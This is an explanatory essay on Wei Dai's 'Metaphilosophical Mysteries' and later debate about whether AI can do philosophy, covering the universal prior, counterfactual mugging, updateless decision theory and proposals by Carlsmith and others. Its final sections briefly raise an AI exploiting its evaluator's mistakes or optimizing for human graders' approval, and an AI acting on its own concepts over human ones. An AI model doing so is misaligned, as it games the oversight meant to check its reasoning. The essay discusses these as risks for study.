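# Wei Dai's "Metaphilosophical Mysteries" and the problem of AI doing philosophy

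## What Wei Dai asked in 2010

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how people do it. In July 2010 Wei Dai asked how anyone could program a machine to do philosophy correctly, in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. Dai is a computer engineer best known, according to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026), for work in cryptography and cryptocurrency. Many of Dai's readers held a view that Muehlhauser and Helm summarized a little later, that a self-improving AI might grow too powerful for anyone to stop and that the result could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours. They called a very powerful AI whose actions would be good for humanity Friendly AI.

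The post uses some ideas from probability and decision theory. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that scores each possible outcome by how much it wants that outcome, then picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. It would choose a fair coin flip for 100 points or nothing over a certain 40 points, because the flip averages 50. Bayesian updating is a rule for revising beliefs in which each hypothesis gains or loses probability in proportion to how well it predicted the evidence. Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and then sees it land heads. Two-headed is now twice as likely as fair, because a two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so only half the time.

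Updating requires a starting point, and the universal prior is one proposed for all questions at once. It covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs, so "the digits alternate forever" starts with a much higher probability than any pattern that needs a long list of exceptions. Many of Dai's readers considered an agent that combines all of this close to the definition of ideal rationality.

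### Solve philosophy, or solve how to do it

Dai began by saying that to create a Friendly AI, humans would have to either solve most of the outstanding problems in philosophy themselves or solve metaphilosophy. The second option meant working out what philosophy is, how people practise it and how to program an AI to practise it, then leaving the remaining problems to the AI. Humans would have to finish within decades, and Dai was not optimistic about either option.

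Designers who try to solve philosophy directly and write their answers into a machine need to be right about many unrelated questions at once. *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, a 2013 LessWrong post about the plans of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how a Friendly AI team could justify believing that it had complete and correct solutions to diverse philosophical problems, when an outsider would think that very unlikely.

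Dai's case for working on metaphilosophy was weaker. Dai thought metaphilosophy seemed slightly easier, or at least that people had put less effort into it so far, and that there might be easy discoveries left because so few had thought seriously about it. That is a good reason to look, but weak evidence that the problem is tractable, since people also avoid subjects on which nobody can make progress. One commenter pointed out that an academic journal called *Metaphilosophy* was already forty years old, though a journal about the nature of philosophy may not offer much to someone who wants to program it.

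Another commenter doubted that philosophers were the right people to work out how humans philosophize, since that would surely take a lot of neuroscience, psychology and linguistics. A reply in the thread pointed out that before John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern invented expected utility maximization, a theory of good decisions might have seemed to need all those sciences too, but it didn't. The commenter accepted this as reasonable. The example shows that such a shortcut is possible, but not that one exists for metaphilosophy. By 2023, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai was unsure how hard the problem was and reported making little progress on his own.

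### Why should philosophy work at all?

The post's first mystery is why human philosophy seems to work better than we would expect. Dai modeled this question on an older one, why mathematics is so effective in physics. Dai thought that wondering about the older question had helped lead people to the idea that the world is made of mathematics, and that wondering why philosophy succeeds might lead to a similar insight.

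Dai first needed an example of philosophical success to explain, and took it from a single field. People once had no concept of probability. Then they studied gambles and worked out expected value. Later they came to treat probability as a degree of belief, and added Bayesian updating, expected utility maximization and the universal prior. Dai also counted as progress the recent realization that this whole theory is probably wrong or incomplete.

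The example reflects Dai's own history. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai recalled taking up probability theory at about twenty, as a solution to the philosophy of science, and decision theory at about twenty-five, to find out where probability comes from. Decision theory seemed to come from "philosophers trying to do philosophy", and by thirty-five Dai was asking what doing philosophy is.

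Evolution gives no obvious reason for humans to be any good at philosophy. Natural selection keeps what helps an organism survive and reproduce now, and it could not have prepared our ancestors for a problem like Friendly AI. Dai saw no advantage that skill in philosophy would have given foragers or early farmers. General intelligence did not seem to explain the skill either, because Dai believed that some highly intelligent minds, such as expected utility maximizers, would be unable to do philosophy.

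Dai offered three possible explanations and said he had no way to tell which was right. Almost all possible minds might have philosophical ability, with utility maximizers a rare exception. Evolution might have produced the ability as a side effect of selecting for something else. Or the ability might be rare, and humans have it by luck.

The post does not spell out what each explanation would mean for AI, but the consequences differ greatly. If the ability is nearly universal, builders of a capable AI will get it without trying, provided they avoid the few designs that exclude it. Thane Ruthenis defended a related view in AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* (2024), which treats philosophy as dividing reality as a whole into separate fields of study and concludes that human-level AIs would be able to do it. If the ability is a side effect, whether an AI has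 it depends on what produces it in humans and whether the AI has that too. Luck is the worst case, because engineers would then have no reason to expect philosophical skill from any machine they had not deliberately given it. They would have to understand the skill first or copy it from humans.

The explanations also overlap more than Dai's list suggests. Even if the ability is nearly universal, evolution still had to produce the human version, most likely as a by-product of selection for intelligence. The near-universality explanation implies that almost any kind of intelligence would bring the ability with it, while the side-effect explanation traces it to something narrower, some peculiarity of human life.

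### Has philosophy made progress?

Many readers rejected Dai's premise. One objected that professional philosophers disagree about almost everything, including the things Dai had listed as achievements, and that fields tend to succeed to the extent that they become mathematical and stop resembling philosophy. Early psychology seemed to support this, since its founders built theories by introspection and loose analogy, and most of those theories failed once experimenters tested them.

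Dai answered that professional philosophers agreed almost completely on Bayesian updating and expected utility. Commenters disputed this. One who had talked with many philosophers guessed that 80 percent had never encountered either idea. Another cited a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. A further reply pointed out that this figure doesn't measure support for expected utility, because someone can maximize expected utility without being a consequentialist. The critic then added everyone who had answered "other", which brought the total to 55.9 percent, still far from a consensus. The most useful reply came from a graduate student in philosophy, who reported that few epistemologists reject degrees of belief, but that few of the traditional debates in epistemology have been restated in those terms,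 let alone settled.

The dispute over whether philosophers had reached a consensus matters little. Dai himself says the theory they supposedly agreed on is probably wrong, so their agreement could not have shown that they had reached the truth.

Dai's other, better answer was to ask how anyone turns a field into mathematics except by doing philosophy. Before anyone can prove theorems, somebody has to decide what the quantities are and which questions about them make sense. This fits an observation from elsewhere in the thread, that philosophy is roughly the study of confusing questions and that a question stops being philosophy when it stops being confusing. Physics was once natural philosophy, and economics began as an offshoot of moral philosophy. If solved problems always leave the field, philosophers will look unproductive however well they work.

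A sceptic asked what had split off from philosophy in the last 30, 100 or 150 years. One respondent conceded that nothing had in the last 30, and thought it arguable that nothing had in the last 150. Others disagreed. One recalled that psychology was still half philosophy in William James's textbook, and that much of philosophical logic had become mathematical logic by about 1930. Around 1960 Saul Kripke gave the logic of necessity and possibility a rigorous basis, and computer scientists now use that logic. Utility theory and subjective probability moved into economics, mathematics and AI within the same 150 years.

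The sharpest criticism was that Dai had used the word "philosophy" in two senses. The critic wrote that Dai counted mathematics and economics as philosophy to show that philosophy has had successes, then contrasted philosophy with mathematics to show that it is mysterious. Dai had not defined the word, and several readers asked for a definition. A defender replied that philosophy supplies the concepts and motives mathematics needs before it can begin. The critic thought instead that the success of mathematics had inspired philosophy as a rational discipline.

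Dai needed only the modest claim that progress has been more than negligible, and probability and decision theory are enough to support it. But they are the most mathematical part of philosophy, so success there is weak evidence that people can make progress in ethics, where a Friendly AI would need it badly. If the success came from a general ability to form clear concepts, it is also easier to see how that ability was useful to foragers. The critic stressed that foraging is much harder intellectual work than city people imagine.

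*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out the Oxford logician Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a science, that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and that it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers. If Williamson is right, Dai's mystery becomes the broader one of why humans can do science at all, and an AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. The post concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be correct.

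### Astronomy, argument and approximation

One reader answered with a parody, "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Astronomy," which follows Dai's text almost line by line. The parodist writes that humans went from having no concept of galaxies to measuring their speed and age, though evolution could not have selected for stargazing on the grounds that we would later need it to escape the planet. The parodist then cites webcams and weasels as proof that a sensitive eye may still fail to make out distant stars, and asks why we are not more like CCTV. Somebody objected that ancient people navigated by the stars, so selection could have favored the ability to see them. The parodist doubted that people did so before agriculture, and added that one of their own eyes, without glasses, could barely see the stars but would surely spot a predator.

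The joke seriously weakens the argument from evolution. Many abilities find their most impressive uses long after they evolved, and the use of eyesight in astronomy is not mysterious for that reason. But we can explain how eyes are able to see galaxies, because lenses gather more light for them and optics explains why the image is reliable. The thread contains no comparable account of how a mind built for daily life arrives at a correct theory of probability. Without one, it is hard to say whether a mind built differently would arrive at the same theory.

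Several commenters tried to explain why humans can do philosophy. One suggested that humans evolved to tell stories and win political arguments, and that minds like that should be able to do philosophy, "albeit not terribly well", which is what we see. Another mentioned the theory that runaway sexual selection favoured people who could manipulate others and resist manipulation, but did not know how to test it. Others pointed out that children have to learn that hidden objects still exist, and that the mental tools they use to build this picture of the world might go on to build more abstract ones. On this account, evolution also left people with a collection of separate heuristics and a drive to make them consistent, and philosophy comes from that drive.

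These proposals have different implications for someone building an AI. If philosophical ability grew out of persuasion, it may be better at winning arguments than at reaching true conclusions, and a machine that acquired it the same way could share the fault. If it grew out of learning about the world, the facts have shaped it at least partly.

Participants also discussed philosophical blind spots that people cannot notice. Humans would never find out that they had such a blind spot, so we need only explain why they can detect some of their mistakes. One participant thought that people nevertheless have fewer hidden blind spots than evolution would lead us to expect, perhaps because a single ability to philosophize, given enough raw intelligence, overcomes them all. Another replied that a jumble of unrelated heuristics would do just as well, since they would rarely all fail in the same place.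 It is not clear how anyone could count hidden blind spots. But which explanation is right matters a lot to an engineer, who might be able to identify and build a single ability but might have to copy a jumble of heuristics whole.

Eight years after the post, a commenter gave the most developed answer in the thread. The commenter argued that humans like to find simple approximations to things, including their own decisions. Some are narrow, such as "chocolate is usually nice", while others are very general, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. We call the most general ones philosophy. They exist because the mind reuses its parts. It uses the same "wanting" for many different objects, for example, so an approximation to wanting covers many cases. A creature with the same urge to simplify but another way of making decisions would also philosophize,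 but end up with different ideas. On this account, philosophical skills might be nearly universal while philosophical ideas are as peculiar to humans as human ethics, so an AI could be an excellent philosopher and still reach conclusions that no human would.

The side-effect explanation is the strongest of Dai's three, largely because it is the only one for which anyone offered a mechanism. In support of luck, one commenter remarked that only minds capable of abstract reflection can wonder about the question, which makes our having the ability less surprising but doesn't explain how it works. Another commenter pointed out that whether the ability is near-universal depends on which minds count as possible, and nobody knows enough to settle that. But the side-effect explanations that appeal to learning or simplification rely on capacities that most intelligent systems would probably need, so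 they imply something close to near-universality.

No one in the thread proposed a test that could separate these accounts, or a way to measure how reliable the ability is outside the few fields where it has visibly worked. Dai has not claimed to have found one since. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, written in July 2026, Dai still wrote that humans had "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress over a very long time on flaws that include being bad at philosophy. A commenter there credited the moral part of that progress to ideas spreading slowly among many people with different blind spots, who can point out one another's errors. If that is right, part of what Dai was trying to explain in 2010 depends on how people interact.

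## Can an intelligent mind be unable to do philosophy?

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai's only example of an intelligent mind that can't do philosophy is the expected utility maximizer. Without it, the post gives no reason to doubt that philosophical ability comes with intelligence. Dai lists two mistakes that such an agent could never notice. It would trust the universal prior even if that prior were wrong, and it would keep updating on evidence even when it shouldn't. The post states each claim in one sentence and relies on older discussions for the arguments.

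### A box that no program can describe

The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised, gives every computer program p a weight of 2^-|p|, where |p| is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. To find the probability of a series of observations, the agent adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with that series. The definition doesn't allow one valid program to be the beginning of another, because the weights would then add up to more than 1. With this rule, a program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit until the bits form a valid program.

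Evidence can make up for a low starting weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a thousand bits of data can offset a thousand extra bits of length. But no amount of evidence can raise a starting weight of zero, because updating multiplies the weight a hypothesis already has.

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens who sell sealed boxes that they claim are halting oracles, hypothetical devices that always determine correctly whether a program will eventually stop. No program can do this, because a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. The aliens give Earth a free sample, and scientists test it in every way they can think of without finding a mistake. Many people are ready to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It uses the universal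 prior, which gives the aliens' claim zero probability because no program behaves like a halting oracle, so the AI attributes the box's perfect record to luck.

The buyers may be wrong. A commenter on the 2010 post pointed out that the box might detect only programs that some enormously long proof shows to halt. A program could do that, so this possibility has a positive probability under the prior, and all the computing power in the universe could not distinguish such a box from a true halting oracle. Another commenter suggested that the human in the story might be a bad philosopher. But Dai needs only the weaker claim that a halting oracle might exist, because a hypothesis that might be true should not have a prior probability of exactly zero.

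Dai considered two priors that cover more hypotheses, but neither is universal. One is based on more powerful computers, with halting oracles built in, and it gives zero probability to computers more powerful still. The other, which Dai had proposed earlier, replaces programs with descriptions in the language of set theory, which can express almost all of mathematics. Each description of l symbols, from an alphabet of n, adds n^-l to the weight of the object it describes. This prior allows for halting oracles, but Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently strong formal language can define truth for its own sentences, since it could then express "this sentence is false". A device that decides whether any sentence of the language is true therefore has no finite description in that language, and the prior gives it zero probability. The same argument applies to any richer language, so no prior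 of this kind is universal.

Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, gave a second argument for the same conclusion. Any distribution proposed as universal gives some objects a probability below an extremely small number with a short name. The first such object can be described briefly in just those terms, so a prior that favours short descriptions should have given it a higher probability. Readers of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai's later list of puzzles, objected that the description has to include the distribution itself, which could be very long, and that the description is no use to a computer that can't calculate the object from it. Dai answered that physics might be uncomputable in a way that would let someone build a device to find the object and show it to us.

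One commenter on the 2010 post asked what follows from an argument that works equally well against every formal system. Such an argument gives no reason to prefer another prior to Solomonoff's, but it does support Dai's claim that an agent with any fixed prior of this kind has a blind spot. It is harder to say whether people escape the problem or just haven't written down their own priors. In 2005 Dai left open whether induction can't be formalized, nobody has found the right formalism yet, or our intuitions are wrong.

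### "The human is in there somewhere"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, thought the example misread the universal prior. In his reading, the prior covers every computable way of predicting what the agent will observe, and does not require the universe itself to be computable. If a human brain is computable, the prior includes the human's way of predicting.

This limits how much better the human can do. Suppose the program for the human's method is K bits long. Its weight is 2^-K, so the agent assigns whatever happens at least 2^-K times the probability the human assigned it. If we score both by the base-2 logarithm of those probabilities, the agent can never fall more than K bits behind, however long they go on. If K is 1,000, the human's greatest possible lead is what they would gain by being certain and right on 1,000 yes-or-no questions while the agent guessed 50–50. A program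 for a real person would be far longer than 1,000 bits, but the limit would still be finite.

Some readers replied that an agent could predict everything that someone who trusts the box will say and still think that person mistaken. That is true, but in Yudkowsky's argument the human's method also predicts the box itself. Whenever the box answers a checkable question correctly, the agent eliminates every program that predicted with certainty that the box would fail. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* added that "expect what the box says" is itself a computable strategy, so the agent would find it. In practice, then, the agent would come to rely on the box. One of Dai's defenders, who had written that an agent with the wrong prior was "screwed forever", withdrew the claim after seeing that the prior covers programs that generate sensory input.

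Dai at first agreed that a computable human couldn't win a prediction game against the universal prior. Two weeks later, Dai argued that people can still make better decisions, because they can reason about numbers they can't calculate. Dai's example is the busy beaver function, BB(n), which is the largest number of 1s that a simple computer with n internal states can print before stopping. It grows faster than any function a program can calculate.

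In Dai's game, a sequence consists of runs of 1s of length BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, each followed by a 0. In each round the player bets on the next symbol. A bet on 1 always pays 2^-100, and a bet on 0 pays 1 if a 0 appears. The runs soon become so long that the payments for betting on 1 throughout a run add up to far more than the prize for predicting the 0 at its end. So although a person can't calculate where the next 0 will come, they can prove that betting on 1 every time is better than any other strategy they could compute.

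The agent with the universal prior does worse. After each run, it assigns a reasonable probability to the next run ending somewhere easy to describe, such as at twice the length of the last. It bets on 0 there and loses the small payment for betting on 1. Since this happens in every run, its losses grow without limit. The K-bit limit still holds, because it applies to predictions stated as computable probabilities. The human wins by proving that one choice has a higher expected payoff than another without calculating either payoff.

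Yudkowsky found part of this potentially convincing, namely that in a universe with uncomputable physics, an agent that reasoned in logic might make better decisions, though it would not predict its sensory experience any better. An agent using the universal prior would then fail much more narrowly than the story of the aliens suggests. If the universe is computable, the example gives no reason to expect it to lose to anyone. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai asked whether an AI that approximated the universal prior might be "good enough".

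It would be good enough for prediction, but perhaps not for philosophy. Whether the universe is computable is a philosophical question, and someone can hold a view on it that doesn't affect any forecast. Nothing in the agent's design corresponds to such a view. If human brains are computable, as Yudkowsky's objection assumes, then machines could have the missing ability too. This agent lacks it because its designers settled in advance what it could believe. Some commenters thought that no intelligent agent would be stuck with its first prior in this way. In effect, they agree with Dai that the design is defective but deny that it counts as intelligent.

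### Losing the coin toss

Dai's second example, about updating, comes from *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post by Vladimir Nesov. Omega, an honest being that can predict your decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. You first hear of the game when Omega tells you the coin has landed tails.

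Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. But an agent that updates on seeing tails gives heads a probability of zero, so it refuses, because paying would cost it $100 and gain it nothing. Omega could have predicted this, so the same agent would have received nothing on heads. Someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused to pay, but here the coin has landed before anyone can sign.

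One reader offered a more familiar version. A company has two $100 lottery tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Another reader agreed that you owe Bob the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you will see Bob again and want him to keep doing you favours, while Omega will never return. Raising the stakes also weakens the intuition that you should pay. In one variant, Omega would have revealed the secrets of Friendly AI if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, so Omega asks you to murder 15 people.

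Dai's answer was updateless decision theory (UDT), which *Towards a New Decision Theory* first set out. The agent regards itself as an algorithm and considers what would follow from each possible output. To predict the agent, Omega has to work out what that same algorithm does, so the choice made on tails also determines what happens on heads. The agent never sets the probability of heads to zero, so it still counts the $10,000 when deciding.

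McAllister (2011) gives a formula for a later version in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before receiving any input, the agent considers every policy f, or way of matching outputs to inputs. For each policy it calculates EU(f) = Σ M(f,E) U(E), where M(f,E) is the probability of outcome E under that policy and U(E) is that outcome's value. It picks the policy with the highest total and follows it whatever input it receives. Here paying has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of zero, so the agent pays.

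UDT also explains why updating usually works. In Dai's example, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn of five red and five white balls, and an agent predicts the colour of each. The policy with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that updates gives the same answers.

It is therefore misleading to say without qualification that Bayesian updating is wrong. The UDT agent doesn't doubt that the coin landed tails. As one critic of the 2010 post argued, the fault may lie only in a naive way of using the updated probabilities to choose an action. UDT also maximizes expected utility, but over whole policies, so the example doesn't show that maximizing expected utility is itself the problem.

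An updating agent can even recognize part of its own problem. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference page, agents that follow the two most common decision theories refuse to pay Omega when asked, but would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Such an agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself, but only to profit from future games. It would still refuse to pay for a coin that landed before the rewrite. A commenter on the 2010 post described a similar AI as realizing that it is better to be "rationally irrational", though only in a limited sense. The AI would have found a useful change to make without discovering that its theory was mistaken.

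It is less clear than it seemed in 2010 whether the theory is mistaken. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you are sure to meet one of the two, paying is the better policy only when the chance of meeting No-mega is below about a third. UDT therefore depends heavily on the probabilities the agent starts with. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* warns that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they would be trapped by their priors. This is awkward for Dai, because his first example criticizes an agent that can't escape its prior.

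In 2010 Dai thought that people on LessWrong agreed that UDT was at least on the right track. By September 2023 Dai was no longer sure even of that. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists seven problems for which Dai knew of no definitive solution. One is that UDT assumes an agent doesn't especially value its own position in the world, while humans seem to care about themselves in particular. Another is that humans can't read their own source code, which UDT agents use to reason about how their choices relate to other agents' choices.

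A third problem comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. Suppose that most of a population uses UDT, a few use ordinary causal decision theory, and nobody knows who is who. When they meet in random pairs, the causal decision theory agents do better. UDT agents cooperate because most of their partners reason as they do, and the causal decision theory agents betray them. Dai wrote that these problems were the main ones left when he mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy.

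### Wrong by whose standard?

The post's second mystery is whether mistakes like these are objective. Dai thought that if the universal prior and Bayesian updating really are wrong, they seem to be wrong for every mind, and an agent that can't see this is defective. By contrast, Dai wrote, borrowing Yudkowsky's terms, that it is hard to do better than to identify morality with a huge computation particular to human minds. Yet "what is rational?" and "what is moral?" are both questions about what one ought to do, and a utility maximizer would not try to answer either. Dai asked why the answer to the second should depend so much more on what humans are like.

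One commenter doubted that losing money betting on a busy beaver sequence shows an agent to be irrational. The commenter argued that making money might not be the agent's goal, and that nobody has a way to read an arbitrary agent's goals that would show it to be irrational. Someone replied that this argument works for choices but not for beliefs, since an agent that loses because it expected a different sequence has made a mistake whatever it wants. The objection also fails in Dai's betting game because the agent there is trying to maximize its payoff and does worse at this than a human.

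The objection is stronger against counterfactual mugging. After the coin lands tails, an agent that cares only about the actual world gets exactly what it wants by keeping its $100. A symmetric version of the game is harder to dismiss. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way. An updating agent sees how the coin landed and reasons that paying can't change what it would have done otherwise, so it refuses and gets nothing. By its own standard, it does worse however the coin lands. But No-mega punishes agents that pay, so this shows only that updating is a mistake in some situations, which is all Dai claimed.

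Dai was less confident in the comments under the post than in the post. In one comment, Dai asked whether "what is the right prior?" is more like "what is the right decision theory?", which seems to have an objective answer, or "what is the right utility function?", which seems to depend on what one values. Dai leaned towards the second but was "highly uncertain". If the second is right, an agent that gives halting oracles zero probability may have unusual priorities instead of a false belief, and the post's first example would no longer be a clear case of objective error.

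But Dai also sometimes suspected that even the question of what to value has an objective answer, and that we are "too stupid or philosophically incompetent" to find it. In that case, an AI that reasoned well enough might discover moral truths that humans have missed. If morality instead depends on human minds, even an AI that reasoned flawlessly would have to learn it from us.

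## How philosophical reasoning might work, and how an AI might acquire it

In 2010 Dai had an example of a mind that can't do philosophy, but no explanation of what people are doing when they do it. Dai began to develop one in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), which proposes that people do philosophy when they face a confusing question, meaning one they have no established method for answering.

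### A method with no stopping point

Dai linked confusion to distributional shift, in which a mind or machine faces situations unlike those it learned from. A program that has learned only to tell cats from dogs will call a toaster one or the other. Dai thought machine learning systems extrapolate more or less at random in such cases, while people sometimes notice that one is unfamiliar and feel confused instead of answering. One of Dai's examples was whether insects deserve moral concern. Everyday moral experience gives little guidance on this, and people use philosophical reasoning to extend that experience.

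One commenter thought Bayesian updating could explain confusion. Someone who has seen a coin land heads a thousand times is almost certain that it always will. If it then lands tails, their beliefs spread out over many hypotheses, and the confusion they feel prompts them to explore before betting again. This explanation works well for surprising evidence but less well for confusion about insects, because a person can know all the relevant biology, encounter no surprises and still not know what to think.

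Dai suspected that philosophy can be applied to any problem, but it is very slow. People have worked on some questions for thousands of years without settling them. Dai thought this was why philosophers have done best when they looked for faster methods instead of answers. For example, they worked out how science should proceed and left the individual scientific questions to scientists. Metaphilosophy would similarly look for faster ways to answer philosophical questions.

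Some readers doubted that this would make the problem easier. One compared it to working on meta-mathematics because you can't understand mathematics. Another expected philosophers to notice the general techniques only after using them to solve many ordinary problems. Dai replied that a class of problems can be easier to understand than one of its members. His example was that a programmer could give an AI a good decision theory without understanding every decision it will face. Dai has since found many problems in his own decision theory, which weakens the example.

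Dai's most precise comparison was with the General Turing Machine, an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary program solves a problem by giving an answer and stopping, but a General Turing Machine can revise its answer. It solves a problem if it revises its answer only a finite number of times and the last version is correct, even if it never stops running.

Such a machine can solve the halting problem, which no ordinary program can. To find out whether a program will stop, it writes "no" and then runs the program. If the program stops, it changes the answer to "yes". It changes its answer at most once and always ends up with the right one. But while the answer is "no", an observer can't tell whether it is final or whether the program will stop later.

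Philosophers are in much the same position as that observer. One commenter pointed out that for about 2,300 years philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. For example, someone who glances at a stopped clock that happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time, but doesn't seem to know it. Nothing about the old definition had shown that it was provisional. Philosophy may be in a worse position than the machine, because a General Turing Machine that solves a problem eventually settles on the right answer, and nobody has shown that human philosophy will.

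### Which parts a machine could learn

Suppose people owned a General Turing Machine, depended on it for important problems and couldn't work out how it was built. Dai thought they might protect it and let it run, or train a machine learning system to imitate it. The imitation could fail because the original has internal states that nobody can observe. Even if the imitation's answers had matched the original's so far, nobody would know whether the two would eventually settle on the same ones.

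Dai made this more concrete by dividing philosophical reasoning into three parts. Part A is proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, and Part B is evaluating them. Part C is using what has come up so far to update a hidden state, which changes how the thinker does A and B from then on. In Gettier's case, thinking of the counterexample belongs to A, and judging that it refutes the definition belongs to B. Philosophers then began to look for similar cases and became harder to satisfy, which belongs to C.

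Dai thought that machine learning might manage B. Engineers could then skip A and C and have a computer search for the arguments that the trained evaluator rates highest. Dai saw some chance that this would work, but no reason to be confident that leaving out A and C would be safe in the long run. A strong search will also find arguments that exploit the evaluator's mistakes, and without C the evaluator would keep the standards it had when its training ended. But A and C looked very hard or impossible for machine learning to acquire. There are too few examples of A to train on, and C can't be observed, since a published paper contains an argument but not the change in its author's judgment.

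Dai's point about producing objections has held up less well than his point about a philosopher's changing sense of what makes a good argument. Language models now produce as many objections to a philosophical position as a user asks for, although experts still rate many of them as weak. A philosopher's changing sense of what makes a good argument is as hard to observe as it was in 2019.

A commenter proposed a way to proceed without fully understanding philosophical reasoning. Researchers would build many models of it, improve them, and compare them with one another and with human reasoning that the models had not seen. The models' answers could differ, as long as each model rated the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous. If this agreement held as the models improved, people could act on whatever most of the models approved.

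Dai answered that researchers could easily miss errors they didn't know to test for. Every model might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has recognized yet. Before Gettier published in 1963, no one would have tested a model on Gettier cases. Agreement among the models would help only if they had different blind spots, which is unlikely if they all learned from the same human writing. Dai considered the plan much riskier than either understanding philosophy as well as we understand mathematics or giving a group of excellent thinkers a safe place to work without time pressure.

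### Is philosophy just another science?

If Timothy Williamson is right that philosophy is an ordinary science, Dai's three parts aren't unique to philosophy, because chemists also propose ideas, evaluate them and develop better judgment. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* argues for automating philosophy on the grounds that its methods overlap heavily with those of other sciences, and adds that thousands of copies of an AI could work on separate subproblems at once.

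Williamson usually takes a supposed difference between philosophy and the sciences and argues that it misdescribes one of them or is minor. He holds, for example, that a philosopher of knowledge studies knowledge itself, just as an ornithologist studies birds and not the word "bird". This contradicts the common view that philosophers study concepts while scientists study things.

A critic in the comments asked why, in that case, we understand philosophy so much less well than mathematics and science. Logic and set theory give an imperfect formal account of mathematics, and the universal prior gives a limited one of science, but philosophy has nothing comparable. Another critic thought that scientists can fix their basic terms and move on, whereas philosophers have to keep asking whether the terms are the right ones. The post's author accepted that the two fields might differ in degree, but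 not in kind.

The missing formal theory is probably not the main obstacle for AI. Developers had no finished theory of science when they trained models to do scientific work, but they did have feedback. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) point out in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that recent reasoning models have advanced fastest on tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the result. Philosophy offers little feedback of this kind, so Williamson may be right about how philosophers work and still be wrong about how easily a machine could learn to do the same. Even so, Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research.

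### Being able to do it and actually doing it

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, published by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in January 2026, treats philosophy as Dai does, as the way people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, says an AI needs both the capability to do this well and the disposition to do it the way people do. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability by default, since an AI that is better than humans at everything is also better at philosophy. He worries more about disposition, because an AI might know exactly how people would apply the idea of honesty to a new situation and still act on a different idea of its own.

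Carlsmith calls the goal "human-like" philosophy, meaning philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, rather than "correct" philosophy, because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For instance, there may be no single right way to extend our present moral practices to medical experiments on pigs, but we may still care that an AI extends them the way we would. In that case, teaching an AI philosophy would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

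Humans don't all philosophize alike. Carlsmith accepts this difficulty and compares it to the question of whose values an AI should serve. A commenter on the essay argues that people disagree so much that a large part of human philosophy must be wrong. Designers would therefore, they argue, have to impose one tradition on everybody, copy the whole range of traditions with their errors, or find some compromise. Requiring that people would endorse the result "on reflection" removes some errors, but different people might still reach different conclusions.

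Carlsmith suggests starting by collecting excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, preferably by people who had to apply a principle to a real new case. Skilled humans would also grade the AI's reasoning, later with AI help for work they can't judge alone. Carlsmith concedes that ethics may be especially hard to grade. Researchers can't check a moral theory against what happened, as they can with old forecasts. He adds that human graders may not be safe to rely on once a superhuman system is optimizing for their approval.

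### A ladder of evaluators

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, giving about 60 percent odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Part of the argument uses Dai's puzzle about evolution as a reason for optimism. Evolution produced some philosophical skill without selecting for it, so developers who select for it directly should do better.

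One of the post's plans relies on good philosophy being easier to recognize than to write. Many people can see that Derek Parfit was an outstanding moral philosopher without being able to match him. Human philosophers would grade AIs and help produce some that are slightly better at philosophy than they are. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. At every stage, the graders would reward good reasoning rather than agreement with their own views.

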